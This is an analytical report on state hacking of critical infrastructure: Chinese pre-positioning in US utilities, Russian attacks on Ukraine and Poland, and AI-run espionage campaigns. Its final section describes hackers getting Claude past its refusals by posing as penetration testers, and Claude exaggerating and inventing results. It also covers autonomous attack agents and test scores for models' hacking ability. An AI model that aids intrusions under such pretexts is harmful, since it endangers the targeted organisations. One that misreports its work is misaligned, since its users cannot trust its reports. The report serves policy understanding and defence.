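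His team agrees with American officials that the group is preparing for a conflict over Taiwan, partly because many victims are in Hawaii, California and Texas. These states have major bases, telecoms links and suppliers that support American forces in the Pacific. But the same places would interest a spy monitoring those forces, so the victims' locations are weak evidence of planned sabotage.

The attacks on utilities are better evidence that China wants more than information, because it would have little reason to go to such trouble for a water company's secrets alone. According to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, Dragos found that in 2025 Volt Typhoon went beyond collecting files from office networks and began to interact directly with devices connected to operational technology. It also took readings from sensors. Dragos believes that a separate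 team, which it calls SYLVANITE, breaks into utilities and then hands the access to Volt Typhoon.

Most of this evidence comes from American agencies and from companies that sell security services, and both gain when people take the threat seriously. Zetter notes that for years these agencies and companies called the group extremely sophisticated while publishing little to support this. Even so, the case for pre-positioning is strong, because several investigators have found that the intruders were interested in the equipment that runs utilities. The evidence shows that China wanted the option to disrupt utilities, but armed forces prepare for many wars that their governments hope to avoid, so it does not show that anyone in Beijing has decided to use that option.

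### Salt Typhoon and the August 2026 seizures

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group often confused with Volt Typhoon, spied on telecoms companies. In 2024 American officials found that it had entered at least nine, including AT&T and Verizon. It collected records of who had called whom, reached systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, and targeted the phones of people in both presidential campaigns. Jones and Lister (2025), who work for the security company Darktrace, say the group has been active since at least 2019 and has taken data in more than 80 countries.

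A *Threat Analysis Report* held by New Jersey's state library treats both groups as laying the groundwork for future disruption. This is possible because an intruder who controls a telecoms company's main routers could interrupt service as well as eavesdrop. DomainTools' *Salt Typhoon* (2024) acknowledges that such access could lead to further attacks but concludes that the group was collecting intelligence. The group's known activities support that conclusion.

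On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had disrupted a third operation. With a court's permission, they seized three internet domains used by a group called QTFY, whose members worked for a company in Nanjing. Its clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army, according to Security Affairs' *FBI Seizes China-Linked Hacking Platforms QScan and QTRouter Used Against Critical Infrastructure*.

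QTFY ran one system that searched the internet for weak points and another that hid where its clients' attacks came from. The FBI told The Record that both systems depended on the seized domains and became inoperable without them (*US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*).

FBI's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists a sample of the group's activity since 2018. These are the entries on energy and water:

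- In May 2018 it looked for weaknesses in the Department of Energy's network and failed to get in.
- In 2021 it installed software for remote access on energy systems in Taiwan.
- In May 2024 it searched for weaknesses at American power and telecoms companies. It stole data from more than 300 organisations around the world, including defence contractors, banks and universities.
- In September 2024 it used previously unknown software flaws against three Energy Department laboratories.
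- In March 2025 it tried and failed to enter an American power company.
- In February 2026 it targeted an American water district.

QTFY and Volt Typhoon appear to be different groups. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, counts QTFY's network as the third that the United States had disrupted since December 2023, after those of Volt Typhoon and another group, Flax Typhoon. But QTFY and Volt Typhoon share some targets. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Volt Typhoon had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

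They could also share a supplier, since Lumen describes QTFY's operation as a "quartermaster" that equipped several Chinese hacking groups. Lumen has not named Volt Typhoon as one of them. The FBI linked QTFY to Salt Typhoon through an intelligence unit that had dealt with both QTFY's company and a firm associated with that group.

QTFY seems to have been mainly a spying operation. Damon Rouse, an engineer at Black Lotus Labs, told Cybersecurity Dive that it was "a classic espionage campaign" and that his team had seen no destructive components. Nikita Shah of CSIS reached the same conclusion in Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign* (2026), citing the campaign's length and the theft of data. The software in Taiwan's energy systems is harder to interpret, because remote access can be used for spying or sabotage.

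| Group | Main targets | Apparent purpose | An American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon | Utilities, transport, telecoms and military suppliers | Preparing for disruption, combined with spying | The FBI cleaned hundreds of hijacked routers. |
| Salt Typhoon | Telecoms companies | Spying on communications | The Treasury imposed sanctions on a linked Chinese company in January 2025. |
| QTFY | Government agencies, hospitals, power and telecoms companies | Spying and selling hacking services | The Justice Department seized three domains. |

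Seizures like this one force the groups to spend time and money rebuilding, but don't remove intruders who already have passwords to a utility's network. Uren adds that a sister network of the one Volt Typhoon lost has since more than doubled in size.

### China's denial and its accusations

The Chinese government denies being behind Volt Typhoon. In August 2024 its embassy in Washington told reporters that the group was a criminal gang, according to Claims Journal (2024). China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center argued in three reports that year that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang called Dark Power, and that American agencies had invented the link to Beijing to win larger budgets and keep their surveillance powers. It also pointed out that the CIA has had software, known from documents leaked in 2017, for planting misleading foreign-language text in its hacking tools.

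The explanation does not fit the victims' experience, although the agencies do have an interest in budgets and the CIA's software was real. A gang that lives on ransoms would have little reason to spend ten months inside a town's utility, study its equipment and never ask for money.

Chinese officials may have been less firm in their denials in private. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, a Chinese official had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as an indirect admission and a warning. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, who said the remarks were somewhat ambiguous.

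Beijing accuses the United States of doing the same. In April 2025 police in Harbin accused America's National Security Agency (NSA) of hacking that year's Asian Winter Games and attacking energy, water, transport and telecoms systems in the surrounding province. They named three people as NSA agents. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security said the NSA had broken into the centre that keeps the country's official time. Power grids, banks and telecoms companies rely on the centre's signals. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the October accusation, and outsiders have little independent evidence to check either accusation.

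### American access to rivals' grids

The accusations are broadly plausible because the New York Times has reported similar American operations elsewhere. In 2016 it described Nitro Zeus, an American plan to disable parts of Iran's power grid, air defences and communications if nuclear talks failed and war followed. The United States shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear deal. In 2019 the newspaper reported that American hackers had placed potentially damaging software in Russia's grid, partly as a warning and partly for use in a conflict. President Trump called the story untrue.

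In January 2026, after American forces seized Venezuela's president, Trump said the lights of Caracas had been "largely turned off due to a certain expertise that we have". The New York Times later reported that a cyberattack had cut the power. None of these cases concerns China's grid, though American planners are unlikely to have ignored it.

American officials call Chinese access to civilian utilities reckless, but international rules give that complaint only limited support. In 2015 a group of United Nations experts, including Chinese and American representatives, agreed that states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. The agreement does not clearly forbid a state from gaining access without disrupting service.

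### Whether the access deters

Jen Easterly, then head of CISA, told Congress in January 2024 that China wanted to be able to cause panic in the United States to deter it from mobilising for a war in Asia. An American president who expected blackouts and dry taps at home might hesitate to defend Taiwan. American access to Chinese or Russian utilities could restrain those governments in the same way. If both sides have access, the argument goes, each may leave the other's utilities alone for fear of retaliation.

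Such a threat is difficult to use because it depends on secrecy. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay pointed out in 2017 that a state can't show a rival its cyber capabilities without helping the rival to defeat them. Unlike a missile, a stolen password becomes useless once the other side learns of it and changes it. A government can hint at its capabilities instead. When the New York Times prepared its 2019 story, officials at the National Security Council said they had no security concerns about publishing it, perhaps because they wanted Russia to take notice.

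China may now have a partial deterrent of this kind. Americans have found enough of Volt Typhoon's work to fear it, and they are not confident that they have removed it all. The discovery has also hurt China, because the United States now hunts for the intruders and has more reason to gain similar access itself.

Hidden access to a rival's networks could make war more likely in a crisis. A government might use its access early if it expected the rival to find and close it. The defender would also have to guess the intruders' purpose, the problem Buchanan described, and Washington could mistake a break-in that Beijing meant as a deterrent for the start of a war.

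### How much remains and whether it would work

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many American networks Volt Typhoon can still enter, and the government's own records may be out of date. American officials have said that any count of victims "is likely an underestimate". Dragos's chief executive, Rob Lee, told The Record that the United States and other NATO countries have compromised sites that "we will never find". He thinks several of the largest electricity companies can detect and remove the group, but many water utilities will never be able to.

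The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve fewer than 10,000 people. Uren describes a six-month government pilot in Texas in which a dozen companies, including Microsoft and Google, will help find and fix weaknesses. He doubts it will achieve much, because the utilities lack the staff to make lasting repairs and the project gives them no money to hire any.

The access might also not work when China wanted it. Utilities replace equipment and change passwords, and operators can often run pumps and switches by hand. Because utilities use different machines, an intruder who attacks one may learn little about the next. Russia has cut power in Ukraine through cyberattacks, but causing outages across a country as large as the United States at a chosen moment would be much harder.

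Local disruption takes less skill. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Segal and Ferren, 2026) describes attacks by Iran-backed hackers on water utilities, which at least 12 American states reported in July 2026. Operators in several states reportedly lost control of some equipment, and water pressure fell. Volt Typhoon appears more capable than these hackers, so it could probably cause at least as much disruption at a poorly protected utility. A few such failures near ports and bases might delay American forces, even if most of the country noticed nothing.

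Outsiders know least about what would make China act. American agencies speak of a "major crisis or conflict", which could mean an invasion of Taiwan, a blockade or the first movement of American ships. Xi may have approved a plan for one of these cases, or he may intend to decide when the time comes. A utility that detected the group logging in during a crisis might not be able to tell in time whether China had decided to act, because the login could look the same as earlier ones.

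## Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine and its neighbours

Since 2014 Russian hackers have attacked Ukraine's elections, electricity, businesses and telephone networks. No other state has such a long public record of attacking another's civilian systems. As far as outsiders know, China has gained access to American utilities but has not used it to disrupt them. Russia has used its access repeatedly, so people can see what such attacks achieve. Victims usually recovered within hours or days. The costliest attack, NotPetya in 2017, did most of its damage outside Ukraine. Western governments blame many of the attacks on Sandworm, a hacking group in Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. Russia denies responsibility.

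### The power cuts of 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine for up to six hours. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) reconstructs the attack from forensic reports and interviews in Ukraine. The hackers, a group known as Sandworm, began in May 2014 by emailing malicious attachments to staff at three electricity companies. They took another five months to reach the systems that control physical equipment, and 14 more to learn how to work them.

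On the day of the attack, the hackers remotely disconnected about 30 substations. They also jammed the companies' phone lines and wiped computers to slow the repairs. Staff restored power by working the switches by hand. All three companies had noticed the intruders months earlier, but none had acted. The electricity lost was about 0.015 per cent of Ukraine's daily use.

Sandworm attempted a more ambitious attack a year later. Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, its software shut down a substation near Kyiv that carried enough power for roughly 600,000 households. The software could also, in theory, disable the devices that protect electrical machinery, which might have caused damage lasting well beyond the outage. This part of the attack failed because the hackers had made a basic error in addressing the equipment. Engineers had learned from the year before and restored full power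 in 75 minutes.

Ukraine restored power quickly partly because its Soviet-era equipment still had manual controls and its staff knew how to use them. A more automated grid with fewer staff might take longer to recover.

### How NotPetya spread

NotPetya, a program that destroyed data and copied itself between computers, reached the rest of the world through a small Ukrainian software company.

1. By May 2017 Sandworm had broken into Intellect Services, which makes M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses use to file their taxes. At least one of the company's servers had gone without updates since 2013.
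2. On 22 June the hackers hid NotPetya in a routine M.E.Doc update. Customers' computers installed it automatically because they trusted the supplier.
3. On 27 June, the day before a public holiday, NotPetya became active. It spread through each victim's internal network without anyone having to open a file.
4. It then scrambled the data on each computer and demanded $300 to restore it. No key existed, so the victims could not have recovered their files by paying.
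5. Multinational companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to their offices elsewhere. NotPetya crossed borders through these private connections and hit several of the companies within hours.

EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyberattacks, records that NotPetya disrupted banks, power companies, airports and the metro in Ukraine. One expert who helped with the recovery told Maschmeyer that it disabled about 500,000 computers there. Outside Ukraine, it hit the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and FedEx's European subsidiary TNT, and stopped work at a port in Mumbai.

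Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days. It rebuilt its network this quickly partly because a power cut had taken its office in Ghana offline, which saved the last good copy of some essential records. Merck had to stop production and borrow HPV vaccine from a US government stockpile, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review*.

Sandworm probably did not intend damage on this scale. Investigators concluded that the hackers had underestimated how far the program would spread, and the victims included the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Some analysts think Russia wanted to frighten foreign companies out of Ukraine, but that would have given it no obvious reason to attack Rosneft. Still, anyone who releases a self-copying program through accounting software used by foreign firms accepts a high risk that it will spread to other countries.

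### Where the $10 billion figure comes from

In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military for NotPetya and said the attack had caused "billions of dollars in damage". Later that year Tom Bossert, Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired that a White House assessment had put the total at more than $10 billion. The government has not published the calculation.

The simplest way to estimate such losses is to add up what companies tell their investors. Cybereason's *NotPetya's fiscal impact revised* used this method and raised its total from $592.5 million to $892.5 million after FedEx reported a loss of $300 million. By the end of 2017 the total was about $1.2 billion. It left out companies that had not reported their losses, including most of those in Ukraine.

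Insurance claims and later reports made a fuller count possible. In a 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher, could trace about $4.9 billion in losses.

| Who lost the money | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Merck | $1.7 billion |
| Saint-Gobain, Mondelez, Reckitt, Nuance and other insured companies | $1.3 billion |
| FedEx and TNT | $1.0 billion |
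| Ukraine | up to $0.56 billion |
| Maersk | $0.3 billion |

The figure for Ukraine's losses from NotPetya is an upper limit. In *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, Johansmeyer traced it to the country's finance minister, who said that the damage might reach 0.5 per cent of GDP but did not explain how he arrived at that number. Johansmeyer thinks the true loss could be as low as $200 million.

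Nobody has shown publicly who lost the other $5 billion. Johansmeyer assigns about $245 million of it to Russia. He assumes that Rosneft and the bank Sberbank would have lost about the same share of their revenue as Maersk and Merck did, then cuts the result by four-fifths because the two Russian companies kept operating. He admits that this fraction is arbitrary. He also assumes that companies that never reported a loss did not lose much, which is reasonable for large listed firms but less so for small private ones.

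These counts also omit most of the harm to the victims' customers. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that disruption passed down supply chains and amplified the initial fall in profits fourfold. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. But when a shipper moved its cargo from Maersk to a competitor, Maersk's loss was partly the competitor's gain, so adding up company losses can overstate the cost to the world economy. The $10 billion figure is a rough estimate, though its order of magnitude is plausible.

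### The forecast for February 2022

As Russian troops gathered around Ukraine in the winter of 2021–22, many experts expected a major cyberattack to accompany an invasion or perhaps replace it. Keir Giles of Chatham House, a London think tank, suggested that Russia could force concessions from Kyiv with cyberattacks on military command systems or civilian infrastructure. Mark Warner, who chaired the US Senate's intelligence committee, feared another attack like NotPetya that would spread to Poland and draw in NATO.

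A few specialists disagreed. In November 2021, *Why Cyber War Is Subversive, and How that Limits its Strategic Value* (Maschmeyer, 2021) argued that strategists overestimated the threat. Two weeks before the invasion, Maschmeyer and the political scientist Nadiya Kostyuk wrote that Russia could not deliver a cyber version of "shock and awe".

The invasion began with a serious cyberattack. About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border on 24 February, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers, including Ukraine's armed forces, to a satellite run by the American company Viasat. A Ukrainian official, Victor Zhora, first called it a huge loss of communications, but later said the army had used the satellite mainly as a backup. In Germany and nearby countries, the wind-turbine maker Enercon lost remote contact with 5,800 turbines, though they kept generating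 power. Viasat shipped about 30,000 replacement modems, and some users were offline for weeks.

The forecasters correctly expected Russia to launch destructive cyberattacks, but greatly overestimated the results. Microsoft counted nearly 40 such attacks in the first six weeks of the war, and they erased files on hundreds of Ukrainian systems. But power, banking and mobile phones kept working in most of the country. In April Sandworm tried to cause another blackout. Ukrainian officials said it would have affected about two million people if they had not stopped it.

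### Why the cyberattacks did so little

Poor preparation explains much of what happened in the first weeks of the invasion. The Kremlin told few people about its plan and expected to take Kyiv within days, so its hackers had little reason or time to prepare for a long war. The cyberattacks that cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 had taken 19 and 31 months to prepare. After the invasion, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer, 2022) argued that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent.

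The attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, supports this explanation. On 12 December 2023 hackers wiped thousands of its servers and cut off about 24 million subscribers. Card terminals and some air-raid warnings stopped working. The company restored service in stages over about a week, and its owner expected to lose $95 million in revenue. Ukraine's security service said that the hackers had been inside the network since at least May, which gave them about seven months to prepare. The attack did far more damage than most of the hurried attacks of 2022, although the security service saw little effect on the army.

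Ukraine's defences also mattered. Ukrainian engineers had eight years of practice, and an American military team had spent the weeks before the invasion searching Ukrainian networks for intruders. A week before the invasion, parliament changed the law so that the government could store its data abroad, beyond the reach of missiles. Security companies helped to stop the April attack on the grid. It is hard to say how much these defences achieved, because the public rarely hears about attacks that fail early.

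Missiles gave Russia a more reliable way to cut Ukraine's power than hacking. Russia began bombing the grid in October 2022, and hackers shut down a substation on the same day as one of the first mass strikes. The strikes did so much damage that few people noticed the hacking. Missile damage can also take longer to repair, because a company can restore a wiped computer from a backup but may wait months for a new transformer. On the night of 13 October 2026, missiles and drones damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without electricity (Global Rift, 2026, *The War on the Grid*). *Russia turns to new tactics to destroy Ukraine's energy grid this winter* (Culverwell, 2026) reports that Russia was trying to cut Kyiv off from the rest of the power system.

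Hackers now sometimes make the effects of the bombing slightly worse. On 2 December 2026, a pro-Russian group replaced the home page of Kyiv's electricity distributor with propaganda. Residents had been using the site to track blackouts (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*).

In the first months of the war, Russia largely spared Ukraine's grid from missiles, perhaps because it expected to govern the country soon. Haste and bad planning therefore explain why hackers caused so few blackouts in that period better than the use of missiles does. Once Russia started bombing the grid, it had much less need for hackers to cause blackouts.

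### The December 2025 attack on Poland

Russia can't bomb the power stations of a NATO member without risking a much larger war, so hacking may be more useful to it in Poland than in Ukraine. On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that responds to cyberattacks, compares the attacks to arson.

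No customer lost heat or power. The hackers had damaged equipment that grid companies used to monitor and control the wind and solar farms remotely, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska calculated that the national grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped. At the heating plant, where someone had been stealing information since March, security software blocked a program meant to destroy the plant's data. Many of the sites were easier to hack because they kept factory-set passwords or didn't require a second login check.

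Investigators took several months to explain another incident that day. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes how hackers stopped a steam turbine at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. Staff restarted it before anyone lost heating. They had first blamed maintenance contractors and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it already knew about the others. If this plant had been the only target, its operators might never have learned the cause.

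Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the hackers' servers and routers matched those of a group linked to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos concluded with moderate confidence that Sandworm, which belongs to the GRU, was responsible.

Both attributions could be partly right, because Russian groups sometimes share access. *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how one group broke into the company in July 2025 and apparently handed its access to Sandworm, which destroyed data there two months later. CERT Polska could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part in the Polish attack. A government may not need to know which Russian agency ordered an attack to decide how to respond to Russia.

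### Whether cyberattacks can be war

The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that no cyberattack had ever been an act of war on its own, and that none was likely to be. By his definition, an act of war must be potentially lethal, be a means of forcing the enemy to do something, and have a political purpose. In his view, politically motivated cyberattacks are new versions of sabotage, espionage and subversion, which are all as old as war.

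The record since then mostly supports him. NotPetya may have served a political purpose, but nobody has shown that it killed anyone or that Russia used it to demand anything. The Viasat attack was part of a war, but Russia fought that war with tanks and missiles. A New Jersey appeals court considered a similar question after Merck's insurers refused to pay for damage from NotPetya because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action". It ruled in 2023 that the exclusion did not apply.

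Stone replied in *Cyber War Will Take Place* that Rid had conflated force, violence and lethality. An air force that destroys an empty bridge has used force and may have committed an act of war, even if nobody could have died. By that standard, a cyberattack that wrecked a power station might also be an act of war. Stone's objection is a good one, but it only changes what people should call such an attack and has no bearing on how well hackers can carry one out.

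### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer's argument is about effectiveness, so evidence can count against it more directly. He treats hacking as a form of subversion, in which the attacker secretly takes control of an opponent's system and turns it against them. This takes fewer resources and is less risky than open force, but it works only while the victim doesn't notice. The need for secrecy leads to what he calls the subversive trilemma, in which an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two.

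- Speed is how quickly an operation produces its effect, counting from when the attacker starts work. A hurried attacker learns less about the target and makes more mistakes.
- Intensity is how badly the attack harms each target and how many targets it reaches. Getting into more systems, or more sensitive ones, gives defenders more chances to notice.
- Control is how well the attacker can command the system and limit the effects. More control takes more study and testing, and usually means attacking fewer targets.

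Stuxnet, the program discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had a precise and destructive effect, but it took about five years to develop and still spread beyond its target. Maschmeyer tested the theory on five Russian operations carried out between 2014 and 2017. Besides the power cuts and NotPetya, they included a 2014 attack on the election commission's computers and BadRabbit, a more cautiously designed successor to NotPetya that did not spread by itself.

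| Attack | Known preparation | How it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Staff restored the system from backups within about 20 hours. |
| Power cut, 2015 | 19 months | Staff switched the power back on by hand. |
| Power cut, 2016 | 31 months | The most destructive part failed. |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | It spread out of control and hit Russian companies. |
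| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | It reached only about 200 targets. |
| Viasat, 2022 | Not public | Ukraine's army had other ways to communicate. |
| Kyivstar, 2023 | At least 7 months | Service returned within about a week. |
| Smaller Polish heating plant, 2025 | 11 days | Operators restarted the turbine quickly. |

The attack on the Polish plant fits the theory well. The hackers began exploring the route into the plant on 18 December and attacked on 29 December. Some of their attempts failed, most likely because they had not studied the equipment thoroughly. NotPetya also fits, since it was fast and large but its makers could not control it.

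BadRabbit is a weaker example than Maschmeyer suggests. He counts it as a controlled attack, but about 65 per cent of its victims were in Russia, which is odd if Sandworm was choosing where the damage fell. The Kyivstar attack comes closest to a counterexample, because the hackers hit more than half the country's population and kept most of the direct damage within one company. But they had to stay hidden for seven months, so the attack was not quick. The list of attacks also covers only one main attacker and very different targets, which makes it hard to separate the effect of haste from the effect of choosing a difficult target.

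Jason Healey (2022) objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that Maschmeyer ignored several important factors in concluding that cyber operations have limited use. Maschmeyer replied that states can use these operations in many settings, but that the trilemma applies in all of them.

He also sets a demanding standard for success, asking whether an operation advanced Russia's political goals or shifted the balance of power. Only NotPetya meets it, because of the damage it did to Ukraine's economy. The bombing of the grid also does badly on the first criterion, since Global Rift finds that it has never broken Ukraine's will to fight. Cyberattacks that do not help win a war can still seriously harm the people who live through them.

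### What cheaper skilled labour would change

Maschmeyer lists the long work of highly skilled operators among the main costs of a cyberattack. AI could reduce this cost. Sandworm spent 14 months learning to operate Ukrainian electrical equipment, and AI might shorten such preparation, for example by reading the manuals and writing the software. An attacker could then act sooner, or use the time saved to prepare more thoroughly. This would ease the trilemma but not remove it, because attackers would still have to choose between speed and care.

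AI might also give a state enough cheap labour to study hundreds of small utilities separately and attack each one deliberately. NotPetya, by contrast, reached thousands of organisations by copying itself, which is also why Sandworm lost control of it. A state that chose each target would be less likely than Sandworm to hit its own country's companies by accident. But the more utilities it targeted, the more likely it would be that at least one would discover the plan and warn the others.

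CERT Polska believes that a language model wrote much of the program that destroyed data at the manufacturer in the Polish attack. One part of the code was apparently meant to speed up the destruction but slowed it down. This is only one group's work from 2025, and better models would probably avoid the mistake.

Other limits on cyberattacks depend less on labour. An AI system inside a target's network can still trip an alarm, and it cannot fully rehearse an attack on equipment it has never seen. Defenders can also use AI to look for intruders, and engineers can still drive to a substation and close a switch by hand to restore power. States that use AI will therefore probably be able to carry out many attacks on the scale of those in Poland before they can cause a long national blackout.

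## State hacking campaigns run largely by AI

In September 2025 and October 2026, hackers linked to China ran two large spying campaigns in which AI did most of the hands-on work. People still chose the targets and made the main decisions. No public evidence shows that either campaign disrupted a service, but the same methods could help a state prepare sabotage. British and American agencies have warned that critical infrastructure is at risk. Specialists disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

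### Claude and the September 2025 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

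Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with hacking. The group got round this by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences, according to Paul Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted through what it found. People picked the targets and decided when to move to the next stage. Cyberwarzone's *GTG-1002* notes that a person had to approve each initial break-in.

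Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. That figure is a better guide to who did the labour than to who was in charge. An agent, an AI system that acts on its own over many steps, can send thousands of commands while its operator makes only a few decisions, and those decisions may matter most.

Only a handful of the break-ins succeeded. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. They also depended on Anthropic, which could see what they were doing. Anthropic banned their accounts and told the affected organisations and the authorities, as National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* describes. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published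 the technical traces that would let others check its claims.

Other hackers were soon working in a similar way. The security company Hunt.io found a Chinese-speaking operator using Claude Code and DeepSeek in break-ins across four countries. It then reported a separate campaign in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026).

### Vapor Panda and Artex

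Companies have long paid specialists to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, a practice called penetration testing. Artex, a free tool released in July 2026, automates this work. An operator sets a goal, and a language model divides it into steps, runs security software, reads the results and chooses what to do next. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that attackers adopted Artex within weeks.

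One of them was Vapor Panda, the security company CrowdStrike's name for a China-based spying group active since 2021. The group began using Artex on 17 October 2026. Over the next 11 days it targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, telecoms companies, and American chip and defence firms.

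*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the hackers divided the work between AI agents and a human operator. A main agent gave tasks to other agents, which kept a shared record of what they had learned and tried another route when one failed. The operator chose the targets, gave instructions in Chinese at important moments, and supplied material from earlier leaks. In an attack on a Greek government body, this material included digital keys from 2022 that the victim had probably never changed.

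The agents sent more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a person typing by hand has historically managed about 40, according to Trent's *ARTEX at Scale* (2026). That is roughly 37 times as fast, although an agent may waste many commands on attempts that an experienced hacker would skip. The techniques were familiar. CrowdStrike thinks the group used Artex to get into more places in less time, not to pursue a new mission, according to KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026).

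It is unclear how many of the targets Vapor Panda breached. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine organisations, where it installed software to keep its access. But Trent cites comments to the press that about 70 per cent of the targets, or around 140, showed signs of a break-in. That figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. The most serious known break-ins were at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries.

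Vapor Panda's main mistake was a basic one: the server that controlled its agents intermittently exposed the group's tools, target files and transcripts of the agents' work, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). CrowdStrike recovered some of the transcripts, which is why outsiders know so much about the campaign. A more careful group could be doing the same thing undetected. Bot Mutiny also notes that no government or victim had publicly confirmed the findings, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks.

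The second campaign had about seven times as many targets as the first, and it would have been harder for an AI company to stop. Artex ran mostly on DeepSeek, and hackers can run DeepSeek's open-weight models privately, where account bans have no effect. It also used a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify, so no outsider could tell that model's developer to act.

AI does not speed up every part of an operation. Zorz describes a smaller campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America in which people broke in by hand, looked around for a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they installed an agent, it took three to four days to gain control of the most powerful accounts on the network.

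### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability on practice networks. One imitates a company and requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. Another imitates an industrial site and requires seven. The institute lets a model work without human help and counts how many steps it completes.

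In early 2026 the institute compared seven models released over the previous 18 months. With the same computing budget, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Giving a model ten times the budget improved its results by up to 59 per cent. An attacker can therefore get better results by spending more on computing, without knowing more about hacking.

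In April the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's flaw-finding model. The model took over the whole company network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, but it did not finish the industrial test. Developers have released stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now.

The security company Frenos published a more recent test of attacks on industrial systems in October 2026. It gave ten models information about possible targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach a particular goal. The study included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts to produce a complete attack plan. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, gives these results:

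| Models | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| The three best models | About 90% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models, so the results are hard to interpret. At least one open-weight model did better than three models that Frenos counted among the most capable. Those three might be worse at this kind of planning, or their developers might have trained them to refuse some of the requests. The difference matters because an attacker may find a way round a refusal but cannot so easily make a model better at planning.

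### How a live plant differs

The Frenos models only had to plan an attack. Carrying one out is harder, because a plan that looks right can still fail on real equipment, as part of Sandworm's 2016 attack near Kyiv did. Frenos also told the models about their targets, information that Volt Typhoon spent months collecting at the utility in Littleton.

The British practice networks require a model to act, but nobody defends them, so setting off an alarm has no consequences. At a well-run plant, the staff might notice the intrusion, disconnect the machine and run the pumps by hand. Many plants also have separate safety devices that limit physical damage. A high score therefore shows that a model could probably attack a similar system with weak defences, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could attack a plant whose staff are watching for intrusions.

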